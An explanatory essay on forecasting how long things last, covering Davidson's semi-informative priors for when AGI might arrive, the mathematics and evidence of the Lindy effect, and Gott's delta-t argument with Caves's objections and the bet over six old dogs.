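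The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/M, then with v virtual successes the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(M + n/v). Starting from 1/100, 50 failures reduce the probability to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one and to 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, since 50 failures are neither very surprising nor irrelevant at those odds. He prefers to use between a half and one virtual success. Within that range, the forecast for 2036 changes by less than one percentage point if the first-trial probability is 1/300.

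### When should the count begin?

A count of failures should begin when success first became a serious possibility, but that date is often hard to determine. Laplace's rule gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the count starts in 1800, 20% if it starts in 1956 and 43% if it starts in 2000. The last date is roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable.

A low first-trial probability reduces this problem, because the forecast then depends less on the number of failures. The table gives Davidson's results for the chance of AGI by 2036, with years as trials and one virtual success. One start date is 1650, by which time philosophers had begun trying to represent rational thought in symbols. Another, 5000 BC, is for someone who thinks people have always been trying to automate their work.

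| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

In the last column, a year in the Bronze Age counts as a trial with the same chance of success as a year in the twentieth century. Davidson corrects for this by weighting each year according to world population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years, depending on the measure. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 rises from 0.22% to about 3%.

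This correction changes the stationarity assumption so that the chance of success is constant per unit of population or growth instead of per year. The forecaster still has to choose a measure of effort under which every trial has the same chance of success, without having seen any successes.

### Counting research and computing power

Years are a poor measure of effort in a fast-growing field, so Davidson also counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. He uses percentages because he doesn't know how much research AGI would need, even to an order of magnitude. A trial takes one researcher-year when the field has already done 100, and 1,000 when it has done 100,000.

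He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, gets the same forecast as before. For AI he uses 11%, based on the growth in published papers, so trials accumulate about 2.5 times as fast as in the typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160 ordinary years, and the next 16 count as about 40. This makes the chance of success by 2036 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth adds past failures, which lower the forecast, and future attempts, which raise it. With a first-trial probability as low as 1/300, the added future attempts have the larger effect.

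A third definition counts each 1% increase in the most computing power that anyone has used to develop an AI system as a trial. In 2020 the record belonged to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and that the largest project would spend either $100 million or $100 billion. To set the first-trial probability, he also had to guess how many doublings of computing are worth one doubling of research. He chose about five, based partly on a study of image recognition. These assumptions gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower spending and 13% with the higher.

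He raised his central estimate for this method to 15% after considering biological comparisons. For example, the count might begin only when developers could afford to run as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks, since they would need to test any AGI they built. GPT-3 had used about 300 times that amount. On this view, most of the failures since 1956 don't count, because success was impossible at the time.

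Another of these comparisons does not use a beta prior. It assumes that AGI needs more computing than those two weeks, and probably no more than all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, which is about 20 orders of magnitude more. It spreads an 80% chance evenly over this range, so each order of magnitude starts with a 4% chance. Every failure raises the chance for the next, because fewer possibilities remain before the upper limit. The forecast for 2036 is 15% or 29%, depending on spending. Under Laplace's and Davidson's rules, failure always lowers the chance on the next trial, so neither suits an event with a likely deadline.

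### If the event may be impossible

All the beta priors imply that the event will happen if the trials continue long enough. Someone who doubts this can put part of the prior on the event being impossible, much as Wrinch and Jeffreys put part of theirs on a law holding exactly. For example, a forecaster in 1956 could have given a 20% probability to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule being right.

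The odds in favour of "impossible" start at 1 to 4. As with an exact law, n failures multiply the odds by n + 1, so 64 years of failure raise them to about 16 to 1. Davidson gives the resulting probability of "impossible" in 2020 as 92%, but this calculation gives 94%. Either way, the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 2%.

With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the same record raises the probability that AGI is impossible only from 20% to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. A lower first-year probability therefore gives a higher later forecast in this example. Under Laplace's rule, AGI would probably have arrived early, so its absence is strong evidence against the rule, and the only alternative in the example is that AGI can never arrive, whereas at 1/100, 64 years of failure are unsurprising. Davidson considers the large shift towards "impossible" under Laplace's rule a strong reason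 to choose a first-trial probability below 1/20.

The same updating applies when a forecaster is unsure which first-trial probability to use. If 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight, their weights after 64 failures are 7%, 36% and 56%. Keeping the weights equal would overstate the chance of AGI by 2036 as 9.5%, when the updated weights give 5.4%.

### The estimate for 2036

In 2021, Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%. He gave 30% of the initial weight to each of three definitions of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, then updated on the failure to build AGI so far. He got the 1% figure by using a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and ignoring computing power. For the 18% figure, he used a first-trial probability of 1/100, recent start dates and rapid growth in spending.

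These numbers describe what a person might have believed after spending 1956 to 2020 in isolation, learning each year only how much research and computing had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. They leave out everything AI systems could do by 2020. Davidson intended them as a starting point that people would adjust using such evidence.

He also calculated how the forecast would change if there were still no AGI at the end of 2025. The central estimate falls from 8% to 4.6%, mainly because less time remains. In the version with yearly trials, the forecast falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, but the chance for the next year hardly changes, from 1/364 to 1/369. Improvements in AI since 2021 can raise these figures only if they show up as more researchers or more computing power. A forecaster who looks at the systems themselves may therefore have raised their estimate over the same years.

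### Criticism of the framework

*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is broadly favourable. Epoch agrees that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. It mainly objects that the forecast depends very heavily on the first-trial probability, which depends on a subjective choice of reference classes. The summary gives that probability as 4%, but Davidson's central value is 1/300. Taken literally, the summary's figure would raise the yearly-trial forecast for 2036 from 4% to about 15%.

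Sevilla and Erdil, who also wrote for Epoch AI, call the approach a solid choice when reference classes are available, but find the number of virtual successes poorly justified. They prefer their own formula for quick estimates because it needs fewer judgements. However, it needs fewer only because it fixes the answers to the others in advance, and Davidson showed that those answers are implausible for a new technology.

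Epoch AI also calls the constant chance of success on each trial a "somewhat dubious assumption". Research usually proceeds in steps, so the chance of reaching the final goal should start near zero and rise as researchers complete the earlier steps. Davidson compared the constant-chance model with one that requires several steps in sequence, giving both the same chance of success within the first 100 years. Their yearly chances differed in the early years, but after about 50 years they were within a factor of two of each other.

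They agree because the model with steps contains no information about how many steps are left, and after several decades only one might remain. Information about the remaining steps can change the forecast a great deal. Under Laplace's rule, a single task that has resisted 64 years of work has a 20% chance of completion in the next 16. If AGI is known to need three such tasks, and their difficulties are independent, the chance of completing all three in that time is 0.8%. Evidence that researchers had nearly finished would instead raise the probability of AGI.

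## How the Lindy effect arises

The Lindy effect began as a claim about careers in show business and is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where people in the business met to discuss them. In *Lindy's Law*, the journalist Albert Goldman (1964) reported their theory that a television comedian's life expectancy is "proportional to the total amount of his exposure on the medium". Their advice, however, implied the opposite of the modern effect. A comedian with a weekly programme would probably not last beyond the first season, but one who kept to guest appearances might work into old age. If exposure uses up a comedian's material, a comedian who has made many appearances has less left.

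Mandelbrot reversed this idea in 1982, writing that however much work a person has produced, it will on average continue for an equal additional amount. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) traces his reasoning to a pattern that the statistician Alfred Lotka found in 1926, in which about a quarter as many scientists publish two papers as publish one. In *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb extended the effect to everything without a natural limit on its lifespan, such as books, technologies and ideas. He wrote that a book that has been in print for forty years can expect forty more, and that if it survives another ten, it can then expect fifty. He also wrote that each year of survival doubles the remaining life expectancy, but in his example it adds only one year.

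In its broad sense, the Lindy effect means that expected remaining life grows with age, which happens whenever the hazard rate keeps falling. In the narrow sense, it means that expected remaining life equals age or a constant multiple of age. Ord notes that Taleb officially defends only the broad claim, although his book example uses the narrow sense.

### What "as long again" requires

The narrow claim depends on whether "expected" refers to the mean or the median. Let m(A) be the mean remaining life at age A, and h(A) the hazard rate. Over a short time d, a thing of age A gains about d of life. It survives that time with probability 1 − h(A)d, and its mean remaining life is then m(A + d). So:

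m(A) ≈ d + (1 − h(A)d) × m(A + d)

As d shrinks to zero, this becomes h(A) = (1 + m′(A)) / m(A), where m′(A) is the rate at which mean remaining life grows with age. *Mean residual time*, a mathematical note, uses an equivalent formula to recover the whole distribution of lifespans from m(A).

If mean remaining life is always p times the age, then m(A) is pA and m′(A) is p. The hazard is therefore α/A, where α = 1 + 1/p. The area under this hazard curve from a starting age A₀ to a later age x is α times the natural logarithm of x/A₀, which gives the survival function:

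S(x) = (A₀/x)^α

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent α. *Lindy's Law* (Eliazar, 2017) established the connection, and *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies it to how long signals from alien technology might last. When mean remaining life equals age, p is 1 and α is 2. The hazard, α/A, is infinite at age zero, so the distribution must start at a later age, and the narrow effect cannot hold from the moment something begins.

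For the median remaining life to equal the age, half of the things that reach age A must reach 2A. Under a Pareto distribution, the share that does so is (1/2)^α, so α must be 1. The mean remaining life is then infinite. The period from 2A to 4A is twice as long as that from A to 2A, but only half as many things are alive at matching points in it. Each doubling of age therefore adds the same amount to the mean, and there is no limit to the number of doublings. No distribution can satisfy both the median and mean versions of the narrow effect at every age.

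| α | Hazard at age A | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life | Chance of lasting as long again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5/A | 3A | Infinite | 71% |
| 1 | 1/A | A | Infinite | 50% |
| 2 | 2/A | 0.41A | A | 25% |
| 3 | 3/A | 0.26A | 0.5A | 12.5% |

If the mean remaining life of Taleb's forty-year-old book is forty years, the book has only a 25% chance of lasting that long, and its median remaining life is about 17 years. If the median is instead forty years, the chance is 50%. The mean is higher than the median because a few books last for centuries.

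Lotka's pattern fits the median version of the Lindy effect. If the number of scientists with exactly n papers falls as 1/n², the share with more than n falls roughly as 1/n, which corresponds to an α of 1. A scientist with twenty papers would then have about an even chance of writing at least twenty more. Mandelbrot claimed that the work continues "on the average" for an equal amount. If he meant the mean, his claim requires an α of 2.

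An infinite mean is also a practical problem. Ord warns that when α is 1 or less, the mean depends entirely on lifespans far longer than any in the data. Suppose α is 1 and no book can stay in print beyond 4,000 years. The forty-year-old book then has a mean of 184 years left, but if the limit is 400,000 years, the mean is 368 years. The median is forty years in both cases, so it is the safer figure.

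### Growing sturdier, or losing the weak

Taleb attributes the effect to antifragility, his term for the way some things benefit from shocks. For example, a company might learn from each crisis and handle the next one better. Taleb wrote that an item's robustness is proportional to its life. If robustness means the reciprocal of the hazard rate, then the hazard rate is α/A and lifetimes therefore follow a Pareto distribution.

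He limits the effect to non-perishable things and suggests that they must contain information, as books and ideas do. Ord disagrees on both points. The frogs and grasses that lose most of their offspring early are perishable, but they show the effect over much of their lives. Buildings can also show it, though they seem no more informational than people, whose genetic code directs the repair of their bodies.

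The effect can also arise in a population whose members don't grow sturdier with age. Suppose 1,000 cafés open in a city. Half have a 50% chance of closing each year, and the other half have a 5% chance. In the first year, 27.5% of the cafés close. After five years, only about 16 of the weaker cafés remain, alongside 387 of the stronger ones, and the closure rate for the next year is 6.7%. A new café has a 40% chance of lasting five years, while a five-year-old café has a 75% chance of lasting five more. The survivors' prospects are better because most of the weaker cafés have closed.

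The improvement stops once the weak cafés have closed. A ten-year-old café has a 77% chance of lasting five more years, and no older café has a better chance. The effect continues only if some members of the population have much lower hazards than the rest.

Taleb holds that the effect applies at every level of detail, for instance to each type of car as well as to cars in general. The cafés are a counterexample, since neither type shows the effect by itself. Ord's example is a mixture of radioactive isotopes, which shows the effect even though the atoms of any one isotope have a constant hazard. Taleb also gives this explanation in his book, where he remarks that the technologies prone to ageing are already dead.

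### One thing with an unknown hazard

The same arithmetic applies to a single object of unknown type, such as Ord's atom of unknown half-life. The observer knows only that the atom's constant hazard rate, k, is between 0 and some maximum K, and treats every value in that range as equally likely.

The observer averages e^(−kx), the chance of surviving to age x at a known rate, over all the possible values of k:

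S(x) = (1/K) ∫₀^K e^(−kx) dk = (1 − e^(−Kx)) / (Kx)

As x grows, e^(−Kx) quickly becomes negligible and S(x) approaches 1/(Kx). This is the tail of a Pareto distribution with α = 1. The chance of lasting at least t more after reaching age A therefore approaches A/(A + t), which is Gott's rule. Sevilla and Erdil's calculation gave exactly this formula at every age because it set no upper limit on the rate.

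Dividing the rate at which S(x) falls by S(x) itself gives the observer's effective hazard at age A:

h(A) = 1/A − K / (e^(KA) − 1)

At age zero, the effective hazard equals K/2, the average of the possible rates. As the age A grows, the second term vanishes and the effective hazard approaches 1/A. The table shows the calculation with K set to 1 per year.

| Age in years | Effective hazard per year | 1/A | Chance of lasting as long again |
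|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |

The object's actual hazard rate stays constant as it ages. At the start, rates of 0.1 and 0.9 per year are equally likely. The chance of surviving five years is 61% at the lower rate and 1.1% at the higher one, so an object that has survived five years is about 55 times as likely to have the lower rate. The effective hazard is the average of all possible rates, weighted by their updated probabilities. It falls as the object survives because the high rates lose probability fastest.

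The effect can last only if rates very close to zero are possible. Suppose the observer is certain that k is at least ε, perhaps because a known cause destroys 2% of such objects each year (ε = 0.02). Every term in the average then contains an extra factor of e^(−εx), and the effective hazard approaches ε + 1/A instead of 1/A. The minimum hardly matters while the object is young, because 1/A is much larger than ε. As the object ages, the effective hazard levels off at ε, and further survival stops improving its prospects.

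| Age in years | Median remaining life if k can be near 0 | Median remaining life if k is at least 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | 7 years |
| 50 | 50 years | 19 years |
| 200 | 200 years | 28 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 33 years |

In the last column, the median can't exceed 35 years, the half-life at a constant hazard of 0.02. A forecaster who applies Gott's rule to something very old therefore assumes that no persistent cause of failure keeps its hazard above some minimum. Survival alone can't confirm this. An object's survival for a thousand years is good evidence against a hazard of 0.02, since only about two in a billion would last that long at that rate, but it is weak evidence against a hazard of 0.001.

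The prior's weight near zero also determines α. If the prior density is proportional to k, so that a rate of 0.001 starts out half as plausible as a rate of 0.002, the average is about 2/(Kx)² for large x. This is a Pareto tail with α = 2, so the mean remaining life equals the age. If the density is proportional to 1/√k, which favours small rates, α is 1/2. A uniform prior gives the median version of the narrow effect, but someone with a different view of small hazards could get either of the other values of α from the same record. Ord shows that a Pareto tail can appear even when the hazard rises with age, provided it does not rise too fast.

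### A random walk with a barrier

Taleb proposed another mechanism in 2021. Every object starts with the same robustness, which then moves up or down at random with no overall trend. An object ends when its robustness falls to a fixed minimum, which Taleb calls an absorbing barrier. Ord reports that this gives lifetimes a Pareto tail with an α of 1/2, so an object's median remaining life is three times its current age.

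A gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets $1 on a fair coin follows the same pattern. The gambler's money represents robustness, and $0 is the barrier. Half of these gamblers go broke on the first toss. About 8% are still playing after 100 tosses, and about 4% after 400. Someone who has lasted 100 tosses therefore has about an even chance of lasting 300 more.

Gamblers who have lasted a long time are likely to keep playing for longer because they usually have more money. The game is fair, so the average across everyone who started, including those with nothing left, stays at $1. After 100 tosses, the 8% still playing hold all the money, about $13 each on average. After 400 tosses, their average is about $25. A long run of play is evidence of a large reserve, but it doesn't improve the odds of the next toss.

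Here everyone starts out with the same chances, unlike the cafés, and a shock is as likely to do harm as good, whereas Taleb's antifragile things benefit from shocks. The result also depends on the walk having no trend. If the gambler wins only 49% of tosses, the median remaining run levels off at about 3,500 tosses as the gambler lasts longer. A small, steady loss of robustness therefore has the same effect as a minimum hazard.

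### In the data or only in the estimate

Ord distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in the recorded lifespans of a group, from an epistemic one, which appears in an observer's estimates. An observer with 1,000 atoms of various isotopes would see the empirical effect, because the fraction that decays each year would fall as the unstable atoms disappeared.

If all 1,000 atoms were of one unknown isotope, there would be no such fall. An observer watching only one atom could still reasonably raise the estimate of its remaining life each year it survived. But an observer who watched all of them and saw 100 decay in the first year would know the hazard was about 0.105 per year. Each surviving atom's median remaining life would be about 6.6 years, and further survival would barely change that estimate. The epistemic effect depends on not knowing the rate, so data on similar things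 can remove the effect.

Researchers can test the empirical effect by recording lifespans. The epistemic effect follows from the prior and the evidence, so these records can't refute it, and researchers can only ask whether the prior was reasonable. When someone knows the distribution of lifespans for certain, the two effects coincide.

### How to test for the effect

*Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes a simple test that uses three graphs of the number of survivors against age. The points form a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic if the hazard is constant, and when both axes are logarithmic if lifespans follow a Pareto distribution. A straight line on ordinary axes means the hazard rises with age. The test is to fit a line to each graph and choose the closest match, though the paper warns that all three fits can look good because the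 points are not independent.

The choice of cases matters as much as the graph. A list of ancient books that people still read cannot be used to estimate the hazard, because it leaves out the books that disappeared. A fair test would follow every book published in a given year. A study should also include things that have not ended when it closes, since leaving them out removes the longest lives.

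Another problem arises when records begin after some items are already in use, as *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) explains for computer hard drives. A drive that was already running when the record began is included only because it had survived until then. Other drives from the same purchase may have failed earlier and gone unrecorded, so the surviving drive provides no evidence about the hazard at younger ages.

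### Firms

The clearest negative result is for publicly traded companies. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 of them in North America from 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales, whatever the reason. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of these deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%.

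The hazard was roughly constant, with a half-life of about ten years in every business sector. At that rate, a firm that has been listed for fifty years has about a 3% chance of lasting another fifty, compared with 50% under Gott's rule.

Their estimate of the half-life also depends heavily on whether surviving firms are included. They found a half-life of about seven years using only firms that both entered and left the database during the study. Including firms still in business at the end gave a hazard of 5.8% a year, or a half-life of about twelve years. Slightly fewer firms died in their first few years than a constant hazard predicts, and there may have been more very old firms.

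Daepp and colleagues measured age from a firm's first sales report in the database, which may come long after its founding. Many weak firms fail before they reach the stock market, so the study can't rule out that the risk of failure falls with age among young private businesses. Earlier researchers found higher mortality among young American manufacturing plants and among young newspapers in Argentina and Ireland. But West German businesses were fairly safe just after they opened, probably because they still had their starting capital. A firm's age can therefore help predict its survival early on, even if it is almost useless for that purpose once the firm is listed.

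### Facts, books and theories

The most favourable recent result comes from Karhade (2026). *Not All Memories Age the Same* measured how long a value recorded in a database lasts before a meaningfully different one replaces it, using 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 patient records. Karhade grouped similar kinds of facts and fitted a Weibull distribution to each group. The hazard of a Weibull distribution falls with age if its shape parameter is below 1, as it was in every Wikipedia group and nine of the ten medical groups. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which became more likely to change the longer a patient had been taking them.

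These results support only the broad effect, since a Weibull distribution is not a Pareto distribution. The patients were also simulated, so the medical findings partly reflect the rules programmers wrote into the simulator. A group that mixes stable and changeable facts would show a falling hazard even if each fact's hazard were constant, as with the cafés.

There is less evidence for the most familiar examples. Ord reports no data on how long books stay in print. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* argues that an old theory which still prevails is likely to remain dominant, but it relies on philosophers' accounts of science and doesn't measure how long theories last. It does cite a 1998 study in which career length multiplied by rate of output roughly followed an inverse-square rule like Lotka's.

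### Fossil species

Palaeontologists have argued for decades about whether species show the effect. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed a "Law of Constant Extinction", under which old and young species in any major group are equally likely to die out. *Origins of Biodiversity* describes the later evidence as mixed, because extinction risk falls with age in most cases but rises in others.

*Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) uses a large catalogue of marine fossils to investigate why older genera (groups of closely related species) survive extinctions more often. Its model gives each genus a random toughness that never changes. At each of 84 points in the fossil record, it removes as many genera as actually died out, starting with the weakest. With no adjustable numbers, the model explains 25% of the variation in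 survival rates, but it overestimates how often old genera survive.

They then added chance, so that a tough genus could sometimes die out and a weak one could survive. This version had one adjustable number and explained 64% of the variation. When they also allowed toughness to grow or shrink steadily over time, the fit barely improved, and the best-fitting rate of change was close to zero. The loss of weak genera was enough to produce the overall pattern.

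The preprint is good evidence against a general tendency for genera to grow tougher, at least in this catalogue. But Tikhonov and colleagues tested only for a steady trend, so their result doesn't exclude changes that cancel out across the whole group. Taleb's random walk would involve such changes, because each genus's toughness would be as likely to fall as to rise.

They also found exceptions. Two fairly mild extinctions, which removed 12% and 14% of genera, killed an unusually large number of very old ones. Among fossil insects, *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that age made no clear difference to extinction risk during two stable periods. But during the mass extinction about 252 million years ago, older lineages were more likely to die out than younger ones. The researchers suspect that the older lineages had adapted to the conditions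 that existed before the crisis.

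## Gott's argument from a random moment of observation

Gott's delta-t argument uses only the age of one thing and an assumption about when somebody observes it, whereas studies of firms and fossils estimate a hazard from many recorded lifespans. In a 2000 critique, Caves quotes Gott's account of how he thought of the argument. Gott was touring Europe in 1969 and stopped at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no reason to think his visit fell at any particular stage of the Wall's life, so he treated it as a random moment between the Wall's beginning and its end.

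A random moment in a thing's life has a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the life has passed and three quarters remain, so the remaining time is three times the age. At the end, the remaining time is a third of the age. The Berlin Wall was eight years old when Gott told a friend that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, in 1989.

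The general argument starts from the premise that the fraction of the lifespan already past, A/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The remaining time is at least y times the age whenever A/T is no more than 1/(1 + y), which has a probability of 1/(1 + y). Using the observed age for A and writing y as t/A turns this into Gott's rule, A/(A + t). By the same reasoning, the remaining time has a probability f of falling between two limits:

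A × (1 − f)/(1 + f) and A × (1 + f)/(1 − f)

If f is 50%, the limits are a third of the age and three times the age. If f is 95%, they are 1/39 of the age and 39 times the age. Gott took humankind to be 200,000 years old, so he gave it a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

### Shows, leaders and a baseball team

Gott tested the rule on all 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in the *New Yorker* on 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his paper. He telephoned the theatres to ask how long each show had been open. *Cats* had run for 3,885 days and lasted another 2,663. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had run for only 24 days and lasted another 765, about 32 times its age. Ord reports that by 2016, 42 of the 44 had closed, each within its 95% range.

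The other large test covered the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day. In his 2007 paper, Gott counted 295 correct predictions, 17 wrong ones and one still undecided, a success rate of about 94.6%. He assumed that no leader would stay in office past the age of 100.

These results are good evidence that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary date in the runs of shows and the terms of governments, but much weaker evidence for any single forecast, because the 95% ranges are so wide. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the range for his remaining time in office was three days to more than 13 years. Gott also made a forecast from the constitutional limit of two terms and the records of earlier presidents, which gave 226 to 2,796 more days, and Clinton left office after 2,795.

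Gott compares the two forecasts to a blurred telescope and a sharp one, which can both locate the same star correctly. But the rule gave Clinton a 50% chance of leaving office by 1 October 1993, while the forecast based on the constitution and past presidents gave only a 2.5% chance that he would leave within 226 days, by early January 1994. Someone who relied on the 50% figure would have been badly misled, even though the rule's 95% range was correct.

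Gott also counts a baseball prediction as a success. In 1996 he gave the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, a 95% chance of winning it between 1999 and 5077, and they won in 2005. In his 2008 paper, Caves calculates that under Gott's rule they had a 10% chance of winning by then. If each of the 30 teams had an equal chance every year, the figure would have been 26%. The win is therefore weak evidence for the equal-chance model over Gott's rule, by a ratio of 2.6 to 1.

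### Calibration and accuracy

Ord explains how a method can pass such tests and still give poor forecasts. Suppose that everyone lives to exactly 80, and that on each birthday someone guesses that the person's remaining years will equal their current age. The guesses are too low before age 40 and too high after it, in equal numbers, so the method is well calibrated as a 50% forecast. But its average error is 40 years, while subtracting the person's age from 80 gives no error.

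The 95% range works the same way. It is right at every age from 2 to 78 and wrong at every other age, so it is right for exactly 95% of a lifetime.

Neither result depends on everyone living to 80. Ord draws each person's life as a horizontal bar, with one guess for every year. However long the bar is, the guesses in its first half are too low and those in its second half are too high. So the balance holds for any mix of long and short lives, even though people's risk of death rises steeply with age. Gott calculated from population tables that his 95% range would be right for 96% of people alive in 1993, and presented this as support for the rule, but on Ord's account a result close to 95% was almost guaranteed.

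The guarantee holds on average over all ages. A 20-year-old has far more than an even chance of reaching 40, and a 70-year-old has almost no chance of reaching 140. The rule gives both of them 50%, which is too low for the first and too high for the second, and such errors cancel over all ages. Unless lifespans follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1, someone who knows the distribution can make better predictions.

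### What changes when someone learns the age

Caves objects that the random-moment premise supports Gott's percentages only for someone who does not know the age of the thing observed. Suppose a hostel takes two new guests every day, a tourist who stays for 10 days and a worker who stays for 100. On any given day, it has 10 tourists and 100 workers. The table groups the guests by how long they have stayed so far.

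| Days stayed so far | Number of guests | Chance of staying as long again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 to 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 to 50 | 40 | 100% |
| 50 to 100 | 50 | 0% |
| All guests | 110 | 50% |

A visitor who picks a guest at random, without knowing how long the guest has been there, should give that guest a 50% chance of staying as long again. This is Gott's rule, and it would hold for any other mixture of stays. The chance drops to zero if the visitor learns that the guest arrived 60 days ago, and rises to 100% if the guest arrived 20 days ago. The visitor's moment of arrival was just as random in both cases, but it no longer affects the answer once the visitor knows when the guest arrived.

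Caves builds the general argument in the same order. He starts with a distribution of total lifespans, which represents someone's beliefs about how long things of this kind last. He then imagines many copies of the thing, starting at random times, and keeps only those in progress when the observer looks. Among copies with the same lifespan, every division into past and future is equally common, so half are in the first half of their lives. This holds for every lifespan, so Gott's rule follows whatever the distribution is.

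Once the observer learns the age A, only the copies of that age matter, and the chance of lasting at least t longer is the usual S(A + t)/S(A). The observer would get the same answer without the random-moment premise.

When Gott visited the Berlin Wall, he knew that East Germany had built it in 1961. Caves argues that Gott should have based his forecast on what he already believed about how long such walls last, excluding only lifespans of less than eight years. Caves adds that someone who knows a thing's age is no longer observing it at an arbitrary point in its life. Gott, for example, knew he was seeing the wall exactly eight years after its construction.

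Caves's most extreme example is a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes. If the prisoner wakes to hear it ticking but cannot see the dial, the prisoner can reasonably treat every division of the 30 minutes into past and future as equally likely. If the dial shows that 20 minutes have passed, the prisoner has exactly 10 minutes left, but Gott's rule gives a 2/3 chance of at least 10 more and a 50% chance of at least 20 more.

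### The dispute over the prior

If Caves is right, a forecast from a known age depends on the prior over total lifespans. In 1994 P. Buch wrote to *Nature* with a Bayesian version of Gott's argument. Buch thought this version showed that the argument relied on an unreasonable prior. Gott accepted the derivation but defended the prior.

Buch's calculation multiplies the prior for each lifespan T by 1/T, the probability density of finding a thing with that lifespan at any particular age. Under Gott's rule, a thing of age A has probability A/(A + t) of lasting more than a further time t, so the posterior must be proportional to 1/T² for lifespans above A. The prior must therefore be proportional to 1/T, which is the scale-invariant prior again, applied to lifespans instead of hazard rates.

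Caves argues that the calculation mixes two groups. At the hostel, tourists and workers arrive in equal numbers, so a prior based on arrivals is even. For a guest on day seven, Buch's method would then compare 1/10 for a tourist with 1/100 for a worker, and give odds of 10 to 1 that the guest is a tourist. But the hostel has exactly one tourist and one worker on their seventh day, so the odds are even. The method does not account for workers outnumbering tourists by 10 to 1 among the guests present on any day.

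The same correction applies in general, because an observer at a random moment is more likely to find long-lasting things in progress, in proportion to their lifespan T. The prior for all things of the kind must therefore be multiplied by T. This cancels the 1/T in the likelihood of the observed age and leaves the original prior with lifespans shorter than that age removed. In Caves's analysis, deriving Gott's rule from a known age requires the original prior to be proportional to 1/T², not 1/T.

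Caves points out that if the lifespans of all things of a kind follow 1/T², the lifespans of those in progress at a random moment follow T × 1/T², or 1/T. Gott's rule therefore follows from a 1/T prior over things already in progress. If the 1/T prior instead covers all things of the kind, Caves's calculation gives no usable forecast at any age, because the total weight on long lifespans is infinite.

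In his 2007 paper, Gott accepts Caves's procedure when the distribution of lifespans is familiar, as with presidents, but argues that a vague prior does not need the correction. His example, from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, is a traveller who boards tram number 100 in an unfamiliar town and asks how many trams the town has. A 1/T prior gives an even chance that there are at least 200. Gott shows that the same prior applies to a tram in one's home town if the typical size of towns is unknown. People are more likely to live in large towns, but weighting towns by size and averaging over all typical sizes gives the 1/T prior again.

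That result depends on how Gott applies the weight. He adjusts the distribution separately for each typical size, so being in the town provides no evidence about which typical size is right. For lifespans, this would mean that finding something in progress is no evidence of how long such things typically last. On Caves's reasoning it is evidence, because kinds of things that typically last longer are in progress more often. Caves's correction is more convincing if things start at random times throughout history. In either case, the forecast depends on more than the random moment.

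### The bet on six old dogs

In late 1999 Caves asked people in his physics department for the ages of their dogs. He got a list of 24 and chose the six that were more than ten years old. For each one, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its current age, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, so Gott should have expected to gain $3,000 overall, with only an 11% chance of losing money.

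Gott refused the bet. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes him as saying "I don't do bets" and reports his argument that the rule would work for a dog picked at random from the list. He later wrote that the oldest dogs were special by definition. He expected the 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs, with two puppies as the only likely exceptions.

When Caves checked in May and June 2008, all six old dogs had died. None could have reached twice its age before December 2009, so he would have won $6,000.

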